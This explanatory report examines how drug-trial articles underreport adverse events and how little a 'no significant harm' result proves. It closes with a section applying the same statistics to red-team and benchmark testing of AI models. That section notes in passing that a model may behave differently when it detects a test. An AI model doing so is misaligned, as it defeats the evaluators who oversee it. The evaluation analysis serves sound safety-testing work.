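| All events | 2,008 | 1,438 | 1.4 |
| Total length of events per affected participant, in days | 288 | 141 | 2.0 |

All four rows describe the same patients. Almost everyone reported something during the year, so the first row hides the difference. The first two rows count a person who has one day of loose stools the same as a person who has them every week. The company had recorded how long each event lasted but had not analysed those durations.

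The journal articles reported even fewer adverse events. In the four trials for which Schroll and colleagues could calculate the share, the articles included between 3% and 33% of the adverse events in the clinical study reports. Six of the seven articles stated that "all adverse events were recorded", which may have been true but could easily lead readers to think that the articles reported them all.

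The omissions made orlistat look worse in some respects. In one trial, the clinical study report listed 1,511 events on orlistat and 1,086 on placebo, about 1.4 times as many, while the article gave 483 and 162, about three times as many. The article included only the common events that doctors blamed on the treatment, most of which were probably orlistat's well-known effects on the gut. Its readers would have learned that orlistat upsets the gut but had little chance of noticing an unexpected effect.

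### Judging the cause of each event

Three orlistat articles left out events that the trial's doctors considered unrelated to the treatment, though a doctor who sees one patient can rarely tell what caused an ordinary illness.

Suppose 30 people in a trial have heart attacks on a drug and 20 in an equally large group have them on placebo. The drug probably caused about 10 of the 30, but nothing distinguishes those 10 from the rest, so each of the 30 heart attacks is twice as likely to have happened anyway as to have been caused by the drug. Careful doctors could therefore judge all 30 "unrelated", and an article that printed only related events would show no heart attacks. Researchers can find the extra 10 only by comparing the groups.

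In a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, doctors who did not know which treatment their patients had received blamed the treatment for five deaths. Three of the five patients had been taking the placebo (Ueda, 2026, *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*), so at least three of the five judgements were almost certainly wrong. Five deaths are too few to give a reliable error rate, but if the doctors could recognise deaths caused by albiglutide, most of the deaths they blamed on treatment should have been in the albiglutide group.

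In Study 329, 11 patients on paroxetine and 2 on placebo had serious adverse events. The treating doctors judged that only one of the 11 patients had an event related to paroxetine, and the article reported this judgement, which made the difference between the groups look unimportant. Le Noury and colleagues also found that some doctors knew which treatment a patient was on before they judged the cause of an event. One doctor, who knew that a suicidal patient was on placebo, called the event "definitely related to treatment" because the placebo had failed to help.

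Individual judgements are more useful for effects that hardly ever occur without the drug. For example, if a patient on orlistat finds oil on their underwear, the doctor can identify the cause without a placebo group.

### What a reanalysis cannot recover

A reanalysis can't include events that nobody recorded. Staff in Study 329 relied on an open question about whether patients felt different since starting treatment, and none of the plans or reports for the orlistat trials described how staff should question participants. Le Noury and colleagues also found that at least 1,000 pages were missing from the paroxetine forms they checked.

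Reanalysts make the same kinds of choices as the company's coders. MedDRA lets coders put dizziness under either the heart and circulation or the nervous system, and Le Noury and colleagues chose the first. Partly as a result, they counted 130 cardiovascular events on imipramine, while the company had counted 60. They published their spreadsheets and invited others to try different choices. In an earlier review, Schroll and Gøtzsche had found that nobody had reliably measured how often two coders agree. They also found that modern dictionaries may make harms harder to detect because they split similar events among more terms, so replacing an old company dictionary with MedDRA doesn't remove the problem.

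These two cases also cannot show how common misleading coding is. Researchers picked Study 329 because they already believed that the 2001 article misreported it. The orlistat study covers one drug from the mid-1990s, before current standards for clinical study reports, and Schroll and colleagues checked individual events in only one of its seven trials. A fair estimate would require a random sample of trials and coders with no stake in the result. It would also take a lot of time. Le Noury and colleagues could view the forms only one page at a time through a remote connection, and needed about a thousand hours to read a third of them.

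## Comparisons of journal articles with registries and company reports

Comparing two documents about the same trial is much quicker than reanalysing patient records, so researchers have done it for hundreds of trials. They match a journal article with the trial's registry entry or clinical study report, check that both cover the same patients and period, and count the adverse events in each. Any difference must then come from the reporting and not from the dose, the length of the trial or the way staff asked questions. The method needs a second document, which the public rarely has for tests of AI models, and it can't detect events missing from both.

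*Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* (Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson, 2020) compared clinical study reports, registry entries and journal articles for 24 vaccine studies. The median clinical study report had 1,351 pages, the median registry entry 32 and the median article 11.

### How much the articles leave out

*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) covers 28 evaluations that compared journal articles with other sources, such as registry entries and company reports. Where the evaluations matched documents from the same trials, a median of 46% of the articles contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the other documents. All eleven evaluations that compared the number of events found more in the other sources than in the articles. Someone who read only the articles would have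 missed a median of 64% of the events, with a range of 43% to 100%. For serious adverse events, the range was 2% to 100%.

The direction of this result is much more certain than its size, and the 64% is not an estimate for the average drug trial. Most of the evaluations covered one drug or one class of drugs, often one already under suspicion, and researchers who find a large gap are probably more likely to publish it. Some evaluations also counted incomplete information as missing.

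Random samples from ClinicalTrials.gov avoid some of these problems. Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found no article for half of 594 drug trials that had results on the registry. For 202 trials, they compared the registry entry with the article. The number of serious adverse events in each group appeared in 99% of the entries and 63% of the articles. The registry has an advantage here because its form contains a table for these events and its staff check each submission.

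The registry entries also had gaps. Only 1% gave the number of people assessed for the trial, compared with 65% of the articles, so registry readers could seldom tell how many people had dropped out before randomisation. Only 13% of the entries listed every adverse event, because the registry by default requires reporting of non-serious events only if they affect more than 5% of a group. Even fewer of the articles, 5%, listed every adverse event.

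An article might report no serious adverse events because none occurred. To rule this out, Tang, Ravaud and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, took a random sample of 300 trials whose registry entries listed at least one.

| What a search of the journals turned up | Trials |
|---|---|
| No article | 78 |
| An article covering a different period or different groups | 20 |
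| An article that did not mention serious events | 26 |
| An article stating that there were none | 4 |
| An article without usable totals for each group | 33 |
| Totals that differed from the registry | 44 |
| Matching totals, but an incomplete description of the events or none | 62 |
| Matching totals and a full description | 33 |

The registry listed more than 100 serious events for six of the 30 trials whose articles either didn't mention serious events or reported none. The registry's total was higher in 31 of the 44 trials where the totals differed. Tang and colleagues could not tell which total was right, but random mistakes should have made the articles' totals too high about as often as too low.

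Articles also leave out deaths, which are harder to overlook than most events. Drug companies posted summaries of 142 trials of six antidepressants and antipsychotics on an industry registry that closed in 2011. The summaries listed 1,608 serious adverse events in patients taking the drugs, while the matching articles listed 914. The articles left out 62% of the deaths and 53% of the suicides. These counts exclude patients on placebo, so they don't show whether the articles made the drugs look safer by comparison.

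### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Recent comparisons mostly agree with the older ones, although some of their headline figures exaggerate the problem. In *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials*, Camasso, Herring and colleagues (2026) examined 92 trials involving knee replacement and reported that the registry and the article had mismatched counts of serious events in 95% of them. That figure includes 35 trials for which neither source gave a count. Their comparison of the number of patients affected is more informative. The number was higher in the registry for 36 trials and higher in the article for only 3.

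A stronger US reporting rule took effect in 2017, but Camasso and colleagues found no significant improvement in reporting afterwards. Of the 32 trials that began after the rule took effect, 25 had articles that did not mention deaths. The registry listed no deaths for 28 of the 32, so most of these articles had no deaths to report. The omission is still poor reporting, because readers cannot tell whether nobody died or deaths were left out.

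Articles on trials of COVID-19 treatments were not much better, although the trials began under great public scrutiny. In *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, Strikić and Pranić (2026) compared registry entries with articles for 68 of these trials. The number of patients with serious events differed in 35 trials. The registry figure was higher in 17 of these and lower in 8, and in most of the others the article gave no figure. For non-serious events, the article more often had the higher number, probably in part because of the registry's reporting cut-off. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) reports that totals of serious events differed in 24 of 45 blood transfusion trials, and the registry total was higher in 19 of the 24.

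The gap is smaller in studies that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines and treatments. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2025) found that the number of volunteers with serious events differed between the registry and the article in only 3 of 34 trials. When adverse events of all kinds were counted, at least 696 participants had events that appeared only in the registry, and at least 257 had events that appeared only in an article.

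### What company reports add

A clinical study report should contain more information than a registry entry. *Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately part 1* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) examined events that staff had checked for in every patient, such as weight gain, in trials of the antipsychotic quetiapine for bipolar depression. Public sources contained 159 results, 58% of which had enough detail to calculate the drug's effect. Nonpublic sources contained 636, of which 99% did. These are numbers of results, not of harmed patients, and researchers can produce many results by analysing one measurement in several ways. But the comparison shows that checking every patient is not enough if the measurements stay in the company's files.

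The companion paper, *Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately Part 2*, covers adverse events that staff did not check for in every patient. It includes seven quetiapine trials and 21 trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin for nerve pain. No public source listed all the adverse events that appeared in the nonpublic sources for the same trial, or even all the serious ones.

Hodkinson, Gamble and Smith (2016), in *Reporting of harms outcomes*, compared journal articles with company reports for five trials of orlistat, the weight-loss drug whose maker had recoded diarrhoea as "liquid stools". They counted kinds of event, not patients. In four trials, the articles listed between 0% and 11% of the kinds of serious event. The fifth article, on a trial in adolescents, listed 14 of 19. It left out single cases of convulsions and suicidal thoughts in patients on orlistat, but included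 a case of brain inflammation missing from the company's report.

Hodkinson and colleagues describe the serious events missing from the articles as mild and unrelated to orlistat. That is hard to accept for all of them, because the events include a death on placebo and an ovarian cancer on orlistat. The researchers had reports for only five of the 31 trials they identified. Roche had not sponsored 17 of the others, and the remaining nine predated its disclosure policy.

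The largest gap in serious events was in trials of two related antipsychotics. Hodkinson, Heneghan and colleagues (2021), in *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, found 650 serious adverse events in the company's reports on 35 trials, 130 in the registry entries and 82 in the articles. Even the company's reports left out some adverse events. In 22 reports, these were events that affected less than 5% of a treatment group, and in the other 13, less than 2%.

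### Why the relative risk often stays the same

Adding the missing data usually doesn't change the conclusion about a drug, even though articles omit so many adverse events. Golder and colleagues found 20 meta-analyses (analyses that combine the results of several trials) that had been run both with and without unpublished data. Adding the data narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of them but seldom changed the direction of the result. Three increases in risk became statistically significant, two of them in a review of the antidepressant reboxetine, and one stopped being significant. The conclusions of the other 16 stayed the same.

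This is good evidence that journal articles don't routinely make dangerous drugs look harmless. The HPV vaccine studies also support this conclusion. Their journal articles contained only 31% of the harm data in the company reports, but Jørgensen and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.01 for serious events whichever documents they used.

The main explanation is that an article can omit many events without changing the ratio between the groups. The table shows an invented trial with 2,000 people on the drug and 2,000 on the placebo, in which the article omits 64% of the events in each group.

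| Source | Drug | Placebo | Relative risk | Extra cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | 100 | 70 | 1.43 (1.06 to 1.93) | 15 |
| Article | 36 | 25 | 1.44 (0.87 to 2.39) | 5.5 |

The relative risk hardly changes because the article omits the same proportion of events from both groups, but the harm looks about a third as common as it was. The article's confidence interval also includes 1, so many readers would conclude that the trial found no harm. If the article had omitted only half of the placebo events, the counts would be 36 and 35, and the increase in risk would almost disappear.

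In an exploratory analysis of the HPV vaccine studies, Jørgensen and colleagues compared counts of serious events linked to complex regional pain syndrome, a chronic pain condition. The company reports contained 95 events in the vaccine groups and 57 in the comparison groups (relative risk 1.54, confidence interval 1.11 to 2.14). The journal articles contained 9 and 2 (relative risk 1.94, confidence interval 0.57 to 6.57). The analysis was added after the review had been planned, so it is weak evidence that the vaccines cause the syndrome. But it shows that articles can report a difference in the same direction as the company reports while omitting most of the events that support it.

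The meta-analyses also differed from the matched comparisons in that their unpublished data often came from additional trials, not from events that articles had omitted. Extra trials narrow a confidence interval, but they change the estimate only if their results differ from those of the published trials. Companies may leave a trial unpublished because the drug did not work, even if it was not unusually harmful.

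Researchers can compare estimates only for harms that appear in both sets of documents. Across the five orlistat trials, 311 of the 326 kinds of serious event appeared only in the company's reports, so there was no published estimate to compare. Of these 311, 16 were more frequent on orlistat, 14 were more frequent on placebo, and 281 showed no difference, which doesn't suggest a large hidden harm. But so few patients had each kind of event that the analysis could hardly have detected a moderate increase in any of them. Two differences were statistically significant, in narrowing of a neck artery and in varicose veins, though chance alone will produce a few significant results among hundreds of comparisons. Hodkinson and colleagues could not check either difference by calculating a relative risk, because several trials had no such events on placebo.

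A finding of "no significant difference" between two kinds of document can be weak evidence that they agree. In the risperidone trials, the relative risk of a serious event in the company's reports was 0.70 times that in the articles, but the confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 3.42. The data are therefore compatible with the articles exaggerating the relative risk sevenfold or understating it by more than two-thirds. Among patients with schizophrenia, the company reports on the antipsychotic trials showed a significant increase in serious events and in movement disorders, while the articles did not.

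Golder and colleagues reasonably warn against concluding from 20 examples that unpublished data make no difference, since researchers have published thousands of meta-analyses of harms. For a common harm that journal articles mention, the relative risk they report is probably a fair guide. The articles are much less reliable on how often the harm occurs, and they give no warning of harms they omit.

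### Innocent and selective omissions

Many omissions have an ordinary explanation. Journals limit the length of articles, and the five orlistat articles devoted an average of 757 words to safety. Authors may report only common events, or only the first part of a long trial. One trial of the antipsychotic ziprasidone lasted 60 weeks and had eight serious adverse events, but its article covered only the first eight weeks, when none occurred.

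Lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the number of deaths or serious events in each group, since reporting it takes one sentence. More than half of the articles on the HPV vaccines also had online appendices, where authors could have put full tables.

Articles on trials not sponsored by companies also underreport harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, describes a comparison of articles with the database of the US National Cancer Institute, a public body that had sponsored the trials. The articles underreported mild events and reported severe ones inconsistently. Riveros and colleagues found that adverse event reporting was complete in 50% of articles on industry-funded trials but only 5% of those on academic trials, though their sample included just 20 articles on academic trials.

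A matched comparison can test some of these explanations. If an article states that it includes only events affecting at least 5% of a group, a researcher can apply the same rule to the company's report and see whether anything else is missing. In 70 of the 142 psychiatric trials, the summary and the article gave different numbers of serious events. Different time periods could explain 18 of these differences, and narrower reporting rules another 18. In 24, the article did not give complete data, and in the other 10 it was more informative than the summary.

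An omission explained this way can still do harm, because the authors may have chosen the period or the rule after seeing the results. About 15% of the articles that Riveros and colleagues studied listed only events that differed significantly between the groups. This rule leaves out harms that a single trial is too small to confirm, so nobody can later add them up across trials.

The most useful sign of bias is a difference in omissions between the treatment and comparison groups. The articles on the HPV vaccines left out about 12% of the participants with serious events in the vaccine groups and 9% in the comparison groups, a difference too small to affect the relative risk. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* (2024) describes a more uneven case. Across eight trials of MDMA-assisted therapy, the registry listed 13 serious adverse events and the articles listed 9. All four missing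 events were in people who had received MDMA. Two of them, a cancer that had spread to the brain and a broken collarbone, were probably unrelated to the drug. Readers would have wanted to know about the other two, a fainting episode and a case of suicidal behaviour.

Four events are too few to establish a pattern, and even a clear pattern would not show why the authors left the events out. Many of the researchers whose work Golder and colleagues reviewed could not explain the discrepancies they found, which might have come from careless copying, changes during peer review or a deliberate choice. Telling these causes apart requires evidence of what the authors knew when they wrote, such as the Merck memo that listed the three missing heart attacks four months before the Vioxx article appeared.

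## The statistics of finding no significant harm

Readers who take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference" will misunderstand even an article that includes every recorded event. A difference that is not significant at the usual 1-in-20 level may be due to chance, or it may be a real harm that the trial was too small to confirm.

### How often a trial misses a doubled risk

If a side effect occurs in 0.5% of people on placebo and 1% of people on a drug, a trial with 1,000 people in each group will have, on average, 5 cases on placebo and 10 on the drug. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven in at least one trial in five, so the researchers would report no significant difference. With 5 cases on placebo, they would need about 14 on the drug to report a significant difference.

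Some trials will reach that mark because the counts vary. A study's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Here the power is about 25%, so about three out of four such trials would miss a doubling of the risk.

Researchers usually plan for 80% or 90% power on the primary outcome. For 80% power to detect a change from a rate of *p*₁ to a rate of *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

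*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With rates of 0.005 and 0.01, the formula gives about 4,700 people per group. The table lists the group sizes for other harms whose rate a drug doubles.

| Rate on placebo and on the drug | Power with 1,000 people per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 99% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 45% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 25% | 4,700 |
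| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 5% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | Almost none | 235,000 |

The last row shows why Beasley and Tamura, in a commentary, call robust evidence that a drug does or does not cause rare and serious events "a practical impossibility".

Most trials are far smaller. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 184 drug trials from four leading medical journals and found a median of 556 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, would have about a 60% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of a harm from 5% to 10%, and about a one in six chance of detecting a doubling from 1% to 2%. Tsang, Colley and Lynd (2009) state their conclusion in their title, *Inadequate statistical power to detect clinically significant differences in adverse event rates*. Qureshi and colleagues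 add that trials run to win approval for a drug often have too few events to detect any but the most common harms.

Trials often lack the statistical power to detect even a drug's benefits. *Statistical power, sample size, and their reporting in randomized controlled trials* (Moher, Dulberg and Wells, 1994) found that most trials with negative results were too small to detect a relative difference of 25% or even 50%. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) examined the main efficacy results of 23,551 trials and estimated that the great majority had much less than the usual 80% or 90% power to detect the drugs' actual effects. Researchers choose a trial's size with its main efficacy result in mind, so its power to detect a less common harm is probably even lower.

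Van Zwet and colleagues also point out that significant results from such trials tend to exaggerate the effect. In the example above, a trial that happened to find 14 cases against 5 would make a doubled risk look almost tripled. If a larger trial then found the true, smaller increase, critics could mistake the first result for a false alarm.

### When nobody has the event

Sometimes a trial finds no cases of a feared event at all. If each person has a probability *p* of the event, the chance that all *n* people escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

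(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If none of 1,000 patients has the event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their main example, retold by Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, is a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before an X-ray. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients on the new one had a reaction, but the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for its reaction rate, twelve times the old rate. Even if the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would be about a 78% chance that none of the 167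 patients would have a reaction.

Surgeons have made the same mistake. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. The true rate could have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

The rule also explains a standard that drug regulators use. The guideline *Population exposure*, from the International Council for Harmonisation, accepts 100 patients treated for at least a year as part of a new drug's safety data. If none of them has a serious adverse event, this gives reasonable assurance that the drug causes such events in no more than 3% of patients a year. The guideline calls for companies to treat about 1,500 people in total, many of them for less time. If none of the 1,500 had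 a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be 1 in 500.

These limits assume that staff record every event. If they record only a fraction *s* of events, the upper limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). In the blood pressure trial, patients had mentioned only 6% of the symptoms they later ticked on a checklist. At that rate, if none of 1,000 patients mentioned a symptom, the upper limit on how many had it would be 5% rather than 0.3%.

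Winkler and colleagues criticize the rule because it ignores what doctors already know. They start by assuming that the new agent probably resembles the old one, with a 95% chance that its reaction rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper limit is 0.11%, far below the rule's 1.8%. This is reasonable if the two agents are similar, but most of the reassurance comes from that assumption rather than from the 167 patients. Sponsors usually find it easy to believe that their new drug is safe, so readers have good reason to look at the data alone as well.

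Their second criticism, that people sometimes use the rule's worst case as an estimate, is harder to answer. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule's cautious upper limit for the rate of false alarms understated her chance of having the disorder, putting it at 1.8%, when the best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

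### What a confidence interval excludes

When cases occur in both groups, the confidence interval shows how large a harm the result leaves possible. Each of the three invented trials below had equal numbers of cases in its two groups.

| People per group | Cases in each group | Relative risk | Largest increase compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.00 (0.29 to 3.44) | More than a tripling |
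| 4,700 | 24 | 1.00 (0.57 to 1.76) | 76% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.32) | 32% |

An article on any of these trials could truthfully report no difference in risk. But the first trial doesn't rule out as many as about 12 extra cases per 1,000 people, while the third is good evidence against more than 1 or 2.

Regulators have used this idea to set a standard. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* (Singh and Loke, 2012) describes a requirement that trials of new drugs for type 2 diabetes produce a confidence interval for major cardiovascular events with an upper limit below 1.8. The second and third trials in the table would pass, but the first would fail even though its two groups had equal numbers of events. This requirement gives a company a reason to find events. If staff in the second trial missed half the cases, leaving 12 in each group, the upper limit would rise to 2.22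 and the drug would fail.

A harmful drug is more likely to meet the requirement if many patients stop taking it, because the groups become more alike and the relative risk moves towards 1. Singh and Loke therefore recommend examining both intention-to-treat and on-treatment analyses in trials that aim to rule out a harm.

Confidence intervals also discourage readers from overrating the line between significant and non-significant results. In a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, 14 of 2,605 patients on the drug and 6 of 2,633 in the comparison group had bladder tumours. The investigators set aside 11 tumours found in the first year because they thought the drug could not plausibly have caused them so quickly. Singh and Loke included these but excluded one benign tumour.

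| Tumours counted | Pioglitazone | Comparison | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 6 | 2.36 (0.91 to 6.13) |
| After the first year | 6 | 3 | 2.02 (0.51 to 8.07) |
| All except one benign tumour | 14 | 5 | 2.83 (1.02 to 7.85) |

Only the last row is statistically significant, but all three are compatible with a large increase in risk. Singh and Loke call the last result "conclusive proof" that was available in 2005. That is too strong, because the result depends on how they classified a single tumour. Reading the other two rows as evidence of safety would have been just as wrong. Animal studies had already linked the drug to bladder cancer, which was a good reason to investigate further whichever row doctors relied on.

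### Articles that treat "not significant" as "safe"

Phillips and colleagues found that 47% of their 184 articles tested differences in adverse events for significance, although the trials generally lacked the power for such tests, and that 77% gave no confidence intervals for the differences. Many articles called a treatment "well tolerated" or said it had a "good safety profile", often based on tests that the researchers had not planned in advance.

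One of the 184 trials added clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, to aspirin after a heart procedure. Adverse events affected 14 patients (16.7%) on clopidogrel and 19 (21.8%) on placebo. The article reported "no significant increase in adverse events". The confidence interval for the difference ran from 17 percentage points lower on clopidogrel to 6.6 points higher. Phillips and colleagues criticize the conclusion partly because the trial, with 171 patients, had only 13% power to detect a difference of the size it found.

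That last figure adds little. Greenland (2012) argues that power calculated after a trial provides no valid information beyond the confidence interval. Before the clopidogrel trial began, for example, it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points. But events turned out to be less common on clopidogrel, and the confidence interval excludes a rise that large. Power is most useful for planning a trial, and the interval is a better guide to its results. Neither is very informative here about particular events, such as serious bleeding, because the comparison combines every kind of adverse event.

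Greenland adds that such calculations remain common in internal reports, especially for litigation, where they can make a study look adequate when it had too few people to support any conclusion.

### Showing that a study could have found a harm

A power calculation assumes that patients take the drug and that staff recognize and record the events. A trial has assay sensitivity only if both happen. A trial with 20,000 people can have excellent calculated power and still be unable to detect sexual side effects because nobody asks about them.

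Researchers can check whether a trial was able to detect a harm by adding a positive control, a treatment already known to cause that harm. If 5% of people on placebo, 6% on a new drug and 20% on an older sedating drug report sleepiness, the trial could clearly detect sleepiness, and the low figure for the new drug is some evidence that it rarely causes it. If the figure for the older drug is also 6%, the trial missed a known effect, perhaps because the dose was too low or the staff asked the wrong question, and the result for the new drug is worthless as evidence of safety.

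In trials without such a group, a known side effect of the drug can sometimes serve as a substitute. Orlistat reliably causes oily stools, so if an orlistat trial reported none, readers would have good reason to distrust everything else it reported about side effects. Detecting a known side effect shows only that a trial can detect similar events. VIGOR was very good at detecting stomach bleeds, but that did not show it could detect a rare liver problem.

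### False alarms from hundreds of tests

Looking harder for harms creates the opposite problem. If analysts compare the groups on 200 common types of event, and the drug affects none of them, about 10 comparisons will be significant by chance. About half of those will make the drug look harmful, and the rest protective. Phillips and colleagues warn that such a chance imbalance could lead researchers to stop a trial of a useful drug.

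The standard way to adjust for multiple tests is to require stronger evidence from each one. For 200 tests, this means lowering the usual 1-in-20 limit to 1 in 4,000. In the trial with 1,000 people per group, the chance of detecting a doubling in the event rate, from 0.5% to 1%, would then fall from about 25% to about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 12,000 people per group. Only three of the articles that Phillips and colleagues examined adjusted for multiple tests, and two of those adjusted for the number of treatment groups instead of the number of events.

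A better approach is to treat expected and unexpected harms differently. Researchers can name a few suspected harms before the trial, plan for enough power to detect them, and test for those harms. For everything else, Phillips, Cro and colleagues (2022), in *Visualising harms in publications of randomised controlled trials*, recommend a chart that shows each event's frequency in both groups, with a confidence interval for the relative risk. They say readers should use the intervals to find possible harms to investigate further, rather than treat them as 200 tests. Other trials, or several trials combined, can then confirm or refute each possible harm. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also recommends that authors discuss imprecision and, where relevant, multiple analyses when they describe a trial's limitations.

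Multiple testing is a fair reason to doubt one surprising result among hundreds. But a sponsor would be inconsistent if it dismissed significant harms as luck while presenting non-significant results from the same weak tests as evidence of safety.

### What a clean result from an AI test is worth

Developers often test a model with a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many produce a harmful answer. Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much evidence a test with no harmful answers provides. The ratio is the probability of that result if the model has a worrying rate of harmful answers, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't favor either rate, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence for the acceptable one.

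Kaur takes the acceptable rate to be half the worrying one. For a worrying rate of 1% and a set of 520 requests, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench, the ratio is

(0.99 / 0.995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.07

Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.01%, the ratio is about 0.97, and that person's probability would fall only from 50% to just over 49%. A model with that rate would pass the test about 95% of the time but would produce about 100 harmful answers in a million similar requests.

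Using half the worrying rate for comparison affects the first result considerably. If the comparison were instead with a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio at 1% would be about 0.005 rather than 0.07. At 0.01% it would still be about 0.95, so the conclusion about rare harms doesn't depend on this choice.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur calculates that if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, a clean result must come from 915 requests at a rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. Comparing two models is harder than setting a limit for one. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 requests per model, the same number as in the drug example, and none of the eight test sets Kaur examined was that large. Uplift studies also compare two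 groups, so they need similar calculations.

Adding requests is often an inefficient way to improve a test. A skilled tester or an automated system can instead run a campaign in which each attempt builds on the last. The test's usefulness depends on how much more often the campaign succeeds against a dangerous model than against an acceptable one. The table uses illustrative success rates from Kaur, and the last column shows how much a clean result reduces the odds that the model is dangerous.

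| Test | Success against a dangerous model | Success against an acceptable model | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed requests | 1% per request | 0.5% per request | 14 |
| 520 fixed requests | 0.01% per request | 0.005% per request | 1.03 |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |

One campaign that reliably separates dangerous models from safe ones provides more evidence than five that succeed against almost any model. A developer that reports only a high success rate against dangerous models has therefore left out the success rate against safe models, which is also needed to interpret the result.

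Testers can measure how often a test campaign finds a dangerous ability by running it on a reference model known to have that ability, which serves as a positive control. If the campaign brings out the ability 90% of the time and never gives a false positive, a clean result on a new model has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If it brings out the ability only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.7, and a person who first put the chance of the ability at 50% would lower it only to 41%. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. A high success rate on the reference model can still be misleading if the new model behaves differently when it detects a test.

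The calculations also assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the next. Test requests are often not independent because their writers produce many versions of the same idea. If each idea has 25 versions, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 requests contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. The ratio for a 1% rate then rises from 0.07 to about 0.46. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial, so developers who count every message as a trial make their evidence look much stronger than it is.

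A clean result puts an upper limit on the rate of harm only for requests like those in the test. Kaur found that requests in two popular test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' requests. Real attackers' requests may be closer to those in the tests, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

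## Pooled analyses that found harms single trials missed

A trial with 1,000 people in each group would usually miss a doubling in the rate of a harm from 0.5% to 1%. A meta-analysis of five such trials would detect it more than 80% of the time. Researchers have used meta-analysis to check whether rofecoxib (Vioxx) and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone cause heart attacks.

### How researchers combine trials

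Adding up all the events on the drug and all those on the comparison treatment can mislead, because trials differ in how ill their patients are, how long they last and how many people they assign to each group. Meta-analysts therefore calculate the relative risk within each trial and then average the results. A common method averages the logarithms:

ln *RR* = Σ(*w*ᵢ × ln *RR*ᵢ) / Σ*w*ᵢ

Here *RR*ᵢ is the relative risk in trial *i*, and the weight *w*ᵢ is larger for trials that estimate it more precisely. For rare events, the weight is roughly 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of events in the two groups. A large trial with two heart attacks therefore gets less weight than a small trial with twenty.

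Suppose each of five trials finds 10 cases of a harm on the drug and 5 on placebo, with 1,000 people per group. The relative risk in each is 2.0, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 5.83, so all five articles would report no significant difference. Pooling the five trials leaves the relative risk at 2.0 but narrows the interval to 1.24 to 3.23.

A cumulative meta-analysis pools the results again each time a trial ends. It can show when the evidence of a harm became convincing, and anyone with the data could run one while the drug is still on sale. But frequent checking produces more false alarms. If a drug is harmless and analysts test ten times as the data build up, they have about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference at least once.

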